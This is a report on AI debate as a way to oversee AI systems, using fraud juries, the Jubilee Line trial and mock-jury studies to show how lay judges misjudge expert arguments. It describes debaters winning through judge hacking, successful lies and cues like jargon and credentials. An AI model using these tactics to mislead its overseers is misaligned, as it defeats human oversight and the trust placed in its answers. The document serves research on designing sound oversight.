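# What complex fraud trials teach about AI debate judged by non-experts

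## How does judging an AI debate resemble sitting on a fraud jury?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. In this report, "debate judge" refers to this role, and "trial judge" refers to the judge who presides in a court.

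Jurors and the human judges of AI debates are both lay judges, meaning they must settle a technical question without training in it. Irving and colleagues noticed this similarity. They wrote that in legal argument, experts explain technical detail to juries who know nothing of the field, and that a better understanding of when this process reaches the truth would help people design AI debates. Complex fraud trials are a good place to study the process because the gap between what witnesses and jurors know is about as wide there as it gets in a criminal court.

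### What a fraud trial asks of jurors

In England and Wales, juries of twelve randomly selected people have long tried serious fraud. The judge rules on the law and on which evidence the jurors may hear, and the jurors decide what happened and whether it amounts to the offence. To convict someone of fraud by false representation under the Fraud Act 2006, they must be sure that the defendant dishonestly made a statement, knew that it was or might be untrue or misleading, and meant to make a gain or cause someone a loss. In a company fraud, the statement may be a line in the annual accounts, so the jurors must learn some accounting before they can tell whether it was untrue.

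An anonymous first-time juror described a fraud trial in Counsel, a magazine for barristers. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the largest cases, had brought it against a single defendant, and it ran for about three months. The evidence included some 1,500 documents, many of them 20 or 30 pages long. The jurors had one set of exhibits on laptops but no time to read it in court, and eventually they asked to take it into their retiring room to look through over lunch. The barristers showed two further sets on screens, which the jurors could not call up for themselves. Witnesses struggled to recall events from more than a decade before. Nobody explained at the start what the Fraud Act counts as fraud. The jurors expected the judge to tell them at the end, when some of the evidence would be two or three months old.

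This is one person's memory of one trial, and in some ways it was an easy one, since the defence did not dispute the technical experts' work. When there are several defendants, jurors must reach a separate verdict on each charge against each defendant, and what one defendant told investigators usually counts as evidence only in that defendant's case. If the accounting is in dispute, each side may call its own accountant. Under English court rules, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the side paying them. Honest experts can still disagree, and jurors without accounting training then have to choose between them.

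The jury answers "guilty" or "not guilty" and gives no reasons. The law forbids jurors to reveal their deliberations, which is why the juror who wrote in Counsel described the courtroom and not the jury room. So nobody outside the jury can check whether the jurors followed the accounting or relied on something else, such as which accountant seemed more sure.

### How an AI debate works

AI companies train their models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, which pushes the models towards outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared relying on raters who lack this ability to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist a reason to be lazy and wrong. *Cognitive Science*, a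 research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model writing code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks like these, which their overseers cannot check unaided.

Debate is one such method. If people can no longer see the flaws in a very capable system's work, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain, a second system of similar strength might point them out. The 2018 version has five steps:

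1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The debate judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The instruction might be to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gets a reward at the loser's expense, and training adjusts each debater to win more often.

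After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. Later experiments vary the details of the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), for example, the judge also takes a turn in each round and can question either side.

Irving and colleagues hope that a short debate can settle a question that involves many considerations. Their example is the choice of a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches or air fares. But if both debaters are strong, each has already chosen its best line of argument, so the exchange is also evidence about how the arguments they didn't make would have gone. Similarly, an amateur can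 learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching a game and looking at the score.

This argument has a mathematical version in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. In this version, the debate judge is a fast checking procedure *H* that returns yes or no. Alone, it can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If one AI may supply a supporting argument *x*, the procedure can settle any question *q* for which the right answer is yes exactly when some *x* makes *H(q, x)* return yes. These questions form the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with any *y*, the first debater wins only if there is an *x* such that *H(q, x, y)* is yes for every possible *y*. Under the field's standard assumptions, questions of this form include some that a single adviser could not prove to the same checker. Each further turn adds another "there is" or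 "for every". If the number of turns may grow as a power of the question's length, perfect debaters can settle everything in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. It requires debaters who never miss the best move and a judge who never errs in checking the last step.

With human judges, the scheme rests on an empirical claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a liar has to keep the story consistent with everything the opponent can point to, whereas the honest side needs only one flaw. In one illustration, two players argue over whether a photograph that the judge cannot see shows a cat or a dog. The honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass. But grass would continue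 to the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another lie to protect the first, and the dispute narrows until revealing a single pixel can settle it.

A debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so if false arguments win before a particular judge, training will make both debaters better at making them, and the people running the training will see only confident verdicts. Irving and colleagues were not very worried about debates that end in an honest admission of ignorance, but they wrote that successful lies could be disastrous. They also worried about a debater who opens with something false that the judge already believes.

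Eight years later, the claim still seems to hold only under certain conditions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) got useful results from training with debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but they expect judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the debaters. In judge hacking, a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. On the theoretical side, UK AISI's alignment team accepts that honesty is intractably harder than deception in some debate games, because a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument that would take the honest one impossibly long to refute.

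Researchers usually test whether the opponent adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and nobody argues back. The judge can question the adviser before deciding. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, credit this baseline to Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In the 2026 experiment, debate made people more accurate and consultancy did not. A jury that heard only the prosecution would be in a similar position to the judge in consultancy. The juror in Counsel was in that position for weeks, waiting for the defence after hearing what seemed like half the story.

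### One case, heard twice

In an invented example, a company that makes industrial pumps books £40 million of sales in December, before it has delivered the pumps. Two accountants disagree about whether the rules allow this.

Under IFRS 15, the international accounting standard for revenue, a company records a sale when control of the goods passes to the customer, usually on delivery. An exception covers goods that the seller has billed for but still stores. Among other conditions, the arrangement must have a genuine reason, such as a request from the customer, and the seller must not be able to use the goods or send them to someone else. The first accountant relies on emails in which customers ask the company to hold their pumps. The second relies on the warehouse log, which records some of the same pumps leaving for other buyers in January.

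The prosecution charges the finance director and the sales director with fraud. Its advocate opens the case and calls the second accountant, whom the defence advocates cross-examine. Weeks later, the defence calls the first accountant. The trial judge excludes inadmissible evidence and explains the offence to the jury. Jurors who agree with the prosecution's accountant must still decide what each director knew, because the two may have known different things and a director who honestly misread the standard is not guilty of fraud.

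The AI debate is about a narrower question, whether the rules allowed the company to book the £40 million in December. One debater answers yes and cites the customers' emails. The other answers no and quotes the warehouse log. The first replies that the company soon replaced the missing pumps with identical ones. The second responds that the exception in the standard does not apply if the company could send those pumps elsewhere, and the log records that it did. When a debate goes well, as this one does, the judge ends up comparing one sentence of a rule with one line of a log, which doesn't require an accounting degree. In a consultancy, where the judge would hear only the first debater, the log might never have come up.

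| Role | In the fraud trial | In the AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Barristers for each side, who choose what to stress | The two debaters |
| Expert | Accountants, who owe a duty to the court | The same two debaters |
| Trial judge | Rules on evidence and explains the law | The protocol: fixed rules on turns, length and quotation, and written instructions |
| Juror | Twelve people, who give a verdict on each defendant | The debate judge, usually one person or AI model, who names a winner |

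The comparison with a fraud trial is awkward for the debaters. In court, the advocate argues and the expert testifies, and only the expert has to be impartial. An AI debater does both jobs and is rewarded for winning. A basic debate also has no one in the trial judge's role, so only the opponent can object if a debater misleads.

The comparison has other limits. Irving and colleagues recognised from the start that their debaters may choose which answer to defend, while barristers may not. Many later experiments have assigned the sides, which brings them closer to a trial. One of them, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), copies a trial outright, using detective stories with a known solution. One AI debater accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Each gives one speech to reconstruct the scene, one to argue and one to rebut. Both work from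 the same story and may not invent evidence.

### Who has studied the debate judge

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) was the first sustained call to study the people who judge debates. Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier, because its effect depends on how good the judge already is. A judge who is good enough, and willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, can reach a better result with an honest debater's help than alone. A judge below some threshold of ability rewards arguments that flatter the bias, and debate then makes the result worse. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on, or whether a clean threshold exists, and said that only experiments could settle this.

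AI systems in 2019 could not hold a real debate, so "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed putting people in all three roles: two experts in some field, one of them lying, and a layperson to judge. Its open questions include whether good judges can be told from bad ones, whether training or teamwork helps, and whether skill in judging carries over from one subject to another. One aim was to find "superjudges", by analogy with the amateurs who had beaten many professionals at forecasting world events. The paper lists law among the useful neighbouring fields. It also warns that suitable debaters may be hard to find, because most experts, except possibly those in law, politics or philosophy, have no training in building a coherent but misleading case.

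Irving and Askell had tried a few such debates informally. In one, about theoretical computer science, the lay judge chose the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. They warn against treating two anecdotes as data. Still, a barrister who addresses a silent jury for three months also risks leaving a misunderstanding uncorrected.

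Others have since taken up the programme. Barnes and colleagues used expert debaters and tricky physics puzzles, and wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. UK AISI's cognitive science agenda draws openly on Irving and Askell for its questions, which include whether it helps to give more weight to confident raters or to let raters talk before they decide. Another is whether AI models give off signals like the tone, confidence or crispness that non-experts partly rely on to judge how far to trust a human expert. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that AI training depends on human judgements at every stage, and that hardly anyone has examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgements. In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris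 (2026) proposed "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate, and cautioned that a jury whose members share a bias may amplify it.

Very little of the work on AI debate draws on research about real juries. The studies that UK AISI cites alongside its questions are mostly about perception, group judgement and how people ask questions. Carro and colleagues, who tested panels of judges, open their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim about jury selection but draw almost entirely on the psychology of belief and the wisdom of crowds.

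## How well do jurors understand complex fraud evidence?

The law that bars jurors from disclosing their deliberations also prevents researchers from studying them. In 2009 a court heard the Attorney General's case against a juror who had spoken publicly about a trial that depended on disputed medical evidence. 5RB's *AG v Seckerson and Another* (2009) quotes the juror's phrase "amateurs made to do a professional's job", which anyone studying lay judges would want to ask about. In 1993 the Royal Commission on Criminal Justice recommended changing the law to allow such research, but Ross's *Mock juries, real trials* (2024) still describes live criminal deliberation as almost impossible to study.

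Some jury researchers think people overstate the problem. In Counsel's *exposing the myth*, they point out that they have worked with real juries since 2002 without breaking the law. For instance, they examined every Crown Court jury verdict from 2006 to 2008 and found no evidence of systematic racial bias. But verdicts don't show whether jurors understood the evidence, since a jury can convict a guilty finance director without having followed the accounts.

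Robert Julian, a New York judge, interviewed English judges who had tried Serious Fraud Office cases. *Jury power* (Zander, 2007) reported that these judges wanted to keep juries and believed that juries could cope. Their view is some evidence, because they had watched the jurors for months, but a trial judge can assess jurors' understanding only from their faces, their occasional notes and a verdict without reasons.

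The more direct evidence comes from experiments with volunteers and interviews with jurors. Experimenters can check volunteers' answers, but the volunteers' verdicts have no consequences for a real defendant. Jurors have sat through a real trial, but those who misread a balance sheet usually don't know it and will tell an interviewer that the evidence was clear.

### Experiments with volunteers

In the 1980s the Fraud Trials Committee, under Lord Roskill, considered whether juries were suitable for complex fraud trials, and recommended a smaller tribunal without a jury. Experiments done for the committee by the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit appeared as *Improving the presentation of information to juries in fraud trials* (1986). As the title suggests, the psychologists were looking for better ways to present evidence to lay people. Such experiments can show that comprehension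 depends partly on presentation, but not whether the improved comprehension is good enough to base a conviction on.

*Numerical evidence in commercial fraud trials* (1989) describes a three-month project on presenting figures to jurors. A fraud jury may face hundreds of numerical exhibits, including complicated graphs, balance sheets photocopied from ledgers and large tables covering several years of trading. The researchers redesigned some of this material, then measured how accurately people used it and asked what they thought of it. Redesign could be worthwhile, but some of the new versions did less well than the researchers had hoped. So even specialists in presenting information can't tell by looking at an exhibit whether a lay reader will get the right number from it.

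The best-known English experiment simulated the trial of Kevin and Ian Maxwell, sons of the newspaper publisher Robert Maxwell, over money missing from company pension funds. A London jury acquitted them in January 1996, which added to doubts about whether ordinary people could judge such cases. Reporting the experiment in *Juror competence in processing complex information*, Honess, Levi and Charman (1998) concluded that non-specialists can understand and evaluate the evidence in a complex fraud trial, and are competent to reach a verdict, "with some screening and focused assistance".

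That condition matters because courts pick jurors at random and, as the juror in Counsel found, may give them little help. The Maxwell result therefore supports screened and assisted juries, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

The three researchers explained how they assessed their volunteers in *Juror competence in serious frauds since Roskill* (2003). The tasks included giving a verdict on Kevin Maxwell, but the researchers did not treat the verdict as the measure of competence. They analysed the answers under three headings:

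- reasoning about the prosecution and defence evidence
- reasoning that went beyond the evidence in the trial
- comprehension of the evidence

The invented company that booked sales of pumps still in its warehouse shows why it helps to keep these apart, because three volunteers could return the same verdict in different ways. One might weigh the two sides' evidence and say that the customers' emails explain why the pumps stayed in the warehouse, but not why some left for other buyers in January. Another might say that finance directors always know what is going on, which nobody in the trial has shown. A third might mistake the warehouse log for a list of orders and reason well from that mistake.

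Honess and colleagues concluded that researchers can find usable signs of competent reasoning if people will give interviews or fill in questionnaires. Debate judges can do this, unlike English jurors after a verdict. Accuracy alone is a crude measure of a judge's understanding, because a judge who understands nothing will still be right about half the time in a debate with two possible answers. Asking judges to explain their decisions, and marking the explanations under the same three headings, would show which of them had followed the argument.

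*Members of the jury* (Honess and Charman, 2002) makes clear that the Maxwell research is about the decisions of individual jurors, not of juries that talk a case over. That makes it weaker evidence about juries but more useful for AI debate, where most judges also decide alone.

### Asking real jurors in New Zealand

New Zealand also protects the secrecy of the jury room, and its High Court once held a broadcaster in contempt for approaching jurors. But in 1998 senior judges permitted a project backed by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. For that project, reported in *Juries in Criminal Trials*, Young, Cameron and Tinsley (1999) interviewed 312 jurors from 48 trials, about 54% of those who could have taken part, and asked how each jury had reached its decision.

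The sample is useful here because the researchers deliberately included a significant number of long fraud trials and other potentially complex cases. Besides interviewing jurors, they watched the beginning and end of each trial, obtained the record of the evidence, and asked the trial judge what verdict he or she would have given. They averaged six or seven interviews per jury, so they could compare the jurors' accounts. They acknowledged that jurors might have misjudged their own understanding, that memories had faded in some cases, and that those who agreed to talk might not have been typical.

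Jurors generally had little trouble with expert evidence. In 13 of the 19 trials with expert witnesses, no juror reported any difficulty with the technical side of the evidence. In the other six, usually no more than two or three jurors reported a problem, and another expert or juror eventually cleared it up. The researchers thought that the evidence in five of these six trials had been presented in a needlessly complicated or ponderous way.

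In five trials, at least one juror lacked the knowledge or experience to cope with the technical evidence. Three were fraud trials with several charges, and two of these lasted three weeks or more. Most of the jurors had never come across the kind of transactions at issue. The evidence was monotonous and came with piles of documents full of figures. Jurors had no time to make sense of these documents in court and struggled to connect them to the testimony afterwards.

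Young and colleagues were reluctant to blame jurors' difficulties on fraud itself. Some fraud trials in the sample were short and simple, and some of the hardest cases did not involve fraud. Of the five fraud trials with fairly complex evidence, two seemed to give the jury no difficulty and three seemed to cause some. Three of five is a high proportion, but five trials are far too few to support a general rate.

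In two of the 48 trials, jurors' limited understanding of the evidence contributed to perverse or compromise verdicts, and in a third it contributed to the jury's failure to agree. Weak English contributed to the poor understanding, as did technical difficulty. The low number of affected trials is perhaps reassuring, given how many difficult cases the researchers had chosen, though they would have missed any case in which a whole jury made the same mistake and felt sure of it.

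### The Jubilee Line trial

Researchers could lawfully interview the most closely examined fraud jury in England because its trial collapsed before the jurors began deliberating.

In the 1990s London Underground extended its Jubilee Line eastwards to Stratford. Prosecutors alleged that two men who ran a quantity surveying firm, which works out the cost of building projects, had bribed Underground staff for confidential papers. The first charge was that they used such papers to help a client win a contract. The second, count 2, concerned the extra payments that contractors claim when a job changes. The firm had allegedly obtained the Underground's estimates of what these claims might cost, so that it could push the claims higher.

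Six defendants went on trial at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, on 25 June 2003. The court expected the trial to take six to eight months, but warned the jury that it might take up to 18. It lasted 21 months and cost the public more than £25 million.

HMCPSI, the body that inspects the Crown Prosecution Service, conducted the official inquiry. Its *Review of the Investigation and Criminal Proceedings Relating to the Jubilee Line* (2006) traces much of the delay to a decision the police made long before the trial. To avoid getting bogged down in paperwork, they chose not to investigate whether anyone had made a false claim. The prosecutors therefore had no example of a leaked estimate that had inflated a particular payment. They asked the jury to infer from the defendants' possession of the papers that the defendants meant to use them.

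The defence responded by going through the underlying files to show that nobody had used the leaked reports. One witness from the project, Mr Ibson, faced 13 days of cross-examination. The defence had about 60 files to take him through, and at the end of each it asked whether the file held any evidence that the leaked report had been used against the Underground. In October 2003 the jury sent the trial judge a note asking whether the barristers didn't think "they've made their point". After a week of discussion and legal argument, the prosecution conceded that the files would not prove that anyone had used the reports.

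HMCPSI estimated that without count 2 the prosecution would have finished in October 2003 instead of August 2004. Illness, holidays, paternity leave and legal arguments also delayed the trial. In January 2004 the jury heard evidence on 15 days, for less than two hours a day on average. From the end of September 2003 to mid-August 2004, the days lost outnumbered the days of evidence. Then the first defendant to testify fell ill, and the jury heard only five days of evidence in five months.

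By March 2005 ten jurors remained, one more than the legal minimum. One of them was reluctant to continue because of a dispute over pension payments, and the trial still had months to run. The defence had applied to have the jury discharged, and on 22 March the prosecution stopped opposing the application. The Court of Appeal had held that jurors in a fair trial must remember the evidence themselves, and by the time this jury retired some of it would be two years old. The trial judge agreed. The prosecution then offered no evidence, and the defendants went free.

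HMCPSI cleared the jury of any responsibility for the outcome, but people had understandably blamed the jurors. The prosecution had announced, in effect, that they would not remember the case. This was misleading, because the argument about memory concerned what a court may expect of any jury, and nobody asked these jurors what they remembered. The press also knew about the pension dispute, and The Lawyer's *mind the two year gap* misleadingly reported that the trial ended when "a frustrated juror went on strike". At a meeting with the Attorney General a few days before the collapse, those present had agreed that a jury issue was not the reason for stopping the case. The jurors waited outside the courtroom for five hours, received a brief explanation and learned from the television news that the defendants had been acquitted. One of them wrote to the trial judge that to be "labelled an incompetent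 is not acceptable".

### What the Jubilee Line jurors had understood

*Report on Interviews with Jurors in the Jubilee Line Case* (Lloyd-Bostock, 2005) describes a group discussion with eight jurors, followed by individual interviews with 11 of the original 12. The interviews took place in August 2005, almost five months after the trial ended. During the group discussion, a fraud lawyer on loan from the Serious Fraud Office questioned the jurors about the case. The jurors had no notes or documents and had not had time to refresh their memories.

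As a group, the jurors understood the evidence well. They recalled the charges, particular witnesses and the substance of their testimony. Some could explain why the defence had gone through the files so laboriously. None reported trouble with technical terms, and one claimed to know more about construction than the barristers.

The jurors varied in how well they understood the evidence. They agreed that four of them grasped it especially quickly and helped the rest, while one or two followed less of it, took few or no notes and seemed less interested. One juror admitted relying on others who knew more about contracting, and three more doubted whether they could understand everything. All the jurors said it had helped to talk the evidence over, usually just after leaving court.

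An organisation that recruits one lay person to judge an AI debate might get someone like the four, or someone like the juror who relied on them. It could infer little about which from the average quality of a jury's discussion.

The jurors' main complaint was tedium, especially during the defence case. They could not always tell where a line of questioning was going. The defence counted 46 files of documents, but these were well organised, so the jurors didn't regard them as a serious obstacle. One juror found the total quantity of information a burden, although no single part was hard to understand. Witnesses who appeared out of order, or came back months later to deal with another charge, made the story harder to follow.

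Jurors' comprehension is hard to judge from outside, as a juror's note of 6 January 2004 shows. In what is now known as the "smokescreen" question, the juror asked about the relevance of the cross-examination. The defence took this as a sign that the jury had failed to understand the issues. Lloyd-Bostock thought one could equally say that nobody had made the issues clear. The juror later wrote that the relevance was now plain and apologised for interrupting. The timing may also matter, because the jury had just returned from a month away from the case, from 5 December to 5 January according to HMCPSI's chronology.

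The jury's notes are a poor measure of how well jurors understood the evidence. The transcript extracts contain about 25 notes, and one juror wrote most of the jury's questions. A jury may send no notes because it understands the evidence or because it is lost.

Lloyd-Bostock was cautious about how much the interviews could prove, and warned that jurors who say they understand may not. No one scored the jurors' answers against a list of facts. The jurors also had a motive to show how much they knew, because newspapers had suggested they couldn't follow the case. But they were recalling evidence from up to two years earlier without their notes, which is a harder test than a jury normally faces. They seem to have followed most of what they heard. It is less clear whether they could have reached a sound verdict, because they were still unsure what the prosecution had to prove on count 2.

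HMCPSI warned both sides of the argument over fraud juries not to rely on the case. Its circumstances were unusual, and it was not so complex that the Serious Fraud Office would necessarily have taken it. It became unmanageable largely because of how people had handled it.

### A juror who struggled

The anonymous juror in Counsel sat on a three-month trial in which much of the evidence dealt with company structures, financial reporting, insolvency and liquidation. The juror writes that the jury "struggled to follow it." The Jubilee Line jurors reported no such difficulty with their technical evidence.

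The subject may explain part of the difference. The prosecution's opening speech in the Jubilee Line case explained tendering and contracts in language that most jurors could follow, and at least one juror already knew the construction business. For much of the trial, those jurors also had a room where they could discuss the evidence. In the Counsel trial, all twelve were rarely together outside court for more than about ten minutes. Each account is probably a little biased towards its purpose, since the Jubilee Line jurors were defending their reputations and the juror in Counsel was arguing for changes to how courts try complex fraud.

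The two juries also differed over whether they could see how the evidence fitted together. The Jubilee Line jurors generally felt that they could. The juror in Counsel compares the trial to receiving the pieces of a jigsaw one at a time without ever seeing the picture on the lid. The witness list was alphabetical, so the jurors couldn't tell from it who would appear when. A barrister read out a long list of agreed facts without explaining why they mattered. When the jurors asked what counts as fraud, they received the wording of the Act, which they already had. They waited months for the defendant's side of the story, but he did not testify, and the defence case was over in a few hours.

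The jury convicted unanimously, and the juror writes that they were sure. To defend that certainty, Counsel's juror suggests taking a third of the pieces out of a completed jigsaw of a famous Turner painting, which leaves the ship recognisable. But people can recognise it because they already know the painting. In a fraud case, the missing piece could be the one email that shows what the director honestly believed, and without it the picture might look complete but be wrong. The juror's certainty and the jury's unanimity don't show whether that happened here.

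These jurors felt that they had missed a good deal, but they were still sure enough to convict. This is a reason to doubt that a debate judge's confidence is a sign of comprehension.

### Five kinds of difficulty

The jurors complained about the amount of material, the confusing order of the evidence, unfamiliar concepts, the figures, and uncertainty about which rule to apply. A designer of debates would need a different remedy for each of these problems. How often jurors mention a problem is a poor guide to how much damage it does, because people often don't realize they have misunderstood something, though they do know when they are bored.

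#### Volume

A juror who can understand each document may still lose track when there are several thousand. Most AI debates limit how much the debaters can write, so a debate judge is unlikely to face 46 files, but the source material can still be long. Suppose one debater attacks the pump company's sales by claiming that the company could have sent the pumps to other buyers, but doesn't cite a single entry in the warehouse log. The other debater may then go through the log pump by pump to rebut the claim. The transcript would fill with exchanges that are easy to follow but all end the same way, like the cross-examination of Mr Ibson, and the judge would start to skim.

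In this example the honest side might produce most of the material, because it has to prove a negative. Limiting its space would only help the side that made the vague accusation. It would be better to make the accuser name a document before the other debater has to answer. The Jubilee Line prosecutors eventually narrowed count 2 to a fairly small number of documents, and HMCPSI thought this should have happened before the trial.

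#### Broken sequence

Mr Waboso, an important witness in the Jubilee Line trial, started testifying on 10 May 2004, returned on 22 June and finished on 3 August. Such long gaps are less of a problem in a debate transcript, because a reply usually comes straight after the claim and the judge can scroll back.

The order in which jurors hear evidence can still mislead them. Young and colleagues found that jurors begin building a story early in the trial and use it to select and interpret what they hear later. They will revise the story, but they do so from memories that the old story has already filtered. In the pump debate, a judge who has just read that the customers asked the company to hold their pumps may take awkward log entries for clerical errors.

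Quotation can also hide the order of events. The juror in Counsel describes barristers going quickly through chains of emails and picking out key phrases, so the jury couldn't go back to check dates and times. A debater can quote a customer's request to store the pumps and leave out the date. If the customer wrote in January, the request can't have been the reason for a sale that the company booked in December. A debate judge needs to see the date and the surrounding messages as well as the quoted line.

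#### Hard concepts

Some evidence requires an idea that the juror doesn't have, such as how a liquidation works. When a debate judge lacks such an idea, the transcript may not show it. In the pump debate, the answer depends on who controls the goods. A judge may assume that control means having the pumps on the premises, follow the rest of the debate easily and answer the wrong question. In Irving and Askell's informal debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge similarly misunderstood the question and picked the liar.

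Analogies help, but they can make a weak argument look strong. Mr Ibson explained the danger of the leaked estimates by describing a builder who sees a note showing that a householder has £5,000 to spend, and later works out that the job should cost £3,500. The builder will obviously quote more than £3,500. In cross-examination, the defence brought out what the analogy had omitted. Unlike most householders, the Underground had an expert engineer who checked each claim against detailed evidence before payment. A debate judge who heard only the analogy would think the matter was clear. The opponent has to point out what the analogy omits, and the protocol has to leave enough room for this.

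#### Figures

The fraud evidence here consists more of tables and accounts than of statistics in the strict sense. The New Zealand jurors struggled with long documents full of figures. The redesigned exhibits of 1989 show that a cleaner layout doesn't always help.

Numbers in a debate can mislead even when both sides quote them correctly. Suppose the company billed for 1,000 pumps, and the 30 most expensive went to other buyers. One debater says 97% of the pumps never moved. The other says £4 million of the sales were false. Both statements could be true, but a judge who doesn't notice that the first figure is a share of pumps and the second is an amount of money may think one of the debaters is lying. Asking each debater to state what a percentage is a percentage of would prevent this particular mistake.

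#### Rules for deciding

A lay judge can understand all the evidence and still not know what it has to prove. In one New Zealand trial, the jurors had the charges in writing and clear directions on the law, but largely failed to focus on the key issue of whether the accused had acted dishonestly. In at least 11 trials with several charges, jurors struggled to work out which evidence belonged to which charge. Some jurors also assumed that ordinary words such as "intent" had a special legal meaning that nobody had explained to them.

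The Jubilee Line jurors were waiting for the trial judge to explain count 2 at the end of the trial. By then they would have heard well over a year of evidence without knowing which parts mattered. They could hardly have known, because the lawyers themselves disagreed, which HMCPSI compared to two battles on two different battlefields. The prosecution argued that the leaked papers could have been used to harm the Underground, while the defence tried to show that nobody had used them.

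Debaters can also end up addressing different questions. In the pump debate, one might argue about what the accounting standard permits and the other about what a careful company would have done. Both could be right, and a judge told only to pick the better argument would be choosing which question to answer. The instructions should therefore specify, before the first turn, what would make the answer yes and what would make it no.

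## How do lay judges choose between experts who disagree?

In the pump case, the jurors and the debate judge must both choose between opponents who know more accounting than they do. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) cites the American judge Learned Hand, who complained in 1901 that courts call experts because jurors lack the knowledge to judge such matters, then ask the same jurors to choose between the experts.

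### Two routes to a choice

Psychologists who study persuasion describe two ways a listener can decide whom to believe. In central processing, the listener examines the argument, so a better argument persuades more people. In peripheral processing, the listener relies instead on cues such as the speaker's credentials, fluency, fee or apparent confidence. A juror in the pump case uses central processing when checking the warehouse log against the accounting standard, and peripheral processing when trusting one of the accountants for being a partner in a famous firm.

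Lay judges can often sensibly rely on a cue such as an expert's qualifications, since a well-qualified accountant is probably right more often than a poorly qualified one. But cues don't help when both sides have them, and they mislead judges when the side that is wrong can get them easily.

Whether people judge an argument by its quality or by cues such as its source depends on whether they want to examine it and whether they can. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) describes an experiment in which people heard an argument for a new final-year exam. Some thought a national education commission had written the argument, and others thought a local high-school class had. The supposed source strongly influenced listeners who had no stake in the exam, while those with a stake went by the quality of the arguments. In other experiments, people relied on cues when the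 message was hard to follow or time was short.

Cooper and colleagues assumed that jurors are motivated to reach a fair verdict, so they expected jurors to rely on cues only when the evidence became too hard to understand. This matters for AI debate because researchers often pay judges a bonus for correct answers. A bonus gives judges a reason to examine the argument but doesn't make it easier to understand.

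### Credentials, fees and technical language

To test their prediction, Cooper and colleagues ran a mock trial, in which volunteers hear or read a case and give a verdict. Their 54 volunteers watched an hour-long video in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The employer admitted that the worker had been exposed to PCBs and disputed only whether they had caused his cancer. Each side called one professor, and nobody cross-examined either of them.

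The researchers varied only the testimony of the worker's expert. He had either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer articles. He also spoke either plainly, saying for example that PCBs gave animals liver disease, or in jargon such as "hepatomegaly". Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the plain and jargon versions conveyed equivalent information.

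| Worker's expert | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness | Volunteers who found for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, strong credentials | 96% | 91% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 49% | 64% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 53% | 64% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 70% | 83% |

Better credentials almost doubled the volunteers' estimate when the expert used jargon, but made no significant difference when he spoke plainly. The verdicts are weaker evidence than the estimates because each group had only 12 to 16 people. The paper gives p = .001 for the gap between 91% and 64%, but the correct figure for groups of this size is about .18, so it could easily be due to chance.

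The distinguished expert also did much better when he was harder to understand, which gives such experts a reason to be obscure. The volunteers had followed at least some of the testimony. They averaged 7.3 out of 10 on true-or-false questions about it, with no clear difference between the groups. A memory test alone could therefore fail to reveal that debate judges were choosing by credentials.

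High fees can make lay judges trust an expert less. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments that varied experts' pay, two of which also varied how often the experts testified. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid and testified often. Like the effect of credentials, this effect was strongest when the testimony was complex. But the fee is weak evidence of the testimony's quality, since an expert may be expensive and busy because other people have found their work reliable.

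Technical language can itself sway lay judges. In *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*, Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001) played 120 mock jurors versions of a civil trial that varied in how much information they contained, whether the evidence clearly favoured the people suing, and whether the experts used technical language. When the evidence was clear, technical language made the experts more credible and led to more verdicts for the side the evidence favoured. It also made the evidence harder to process.

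The jurors still kept trying when the evidence was ambiguous. They recalled more facts and came up with more alternative explanations, but those explanations were worse and relied on facts that proved less. So a debate judge who writes a long and thoughtful explanation may still have misunderstood the debate.

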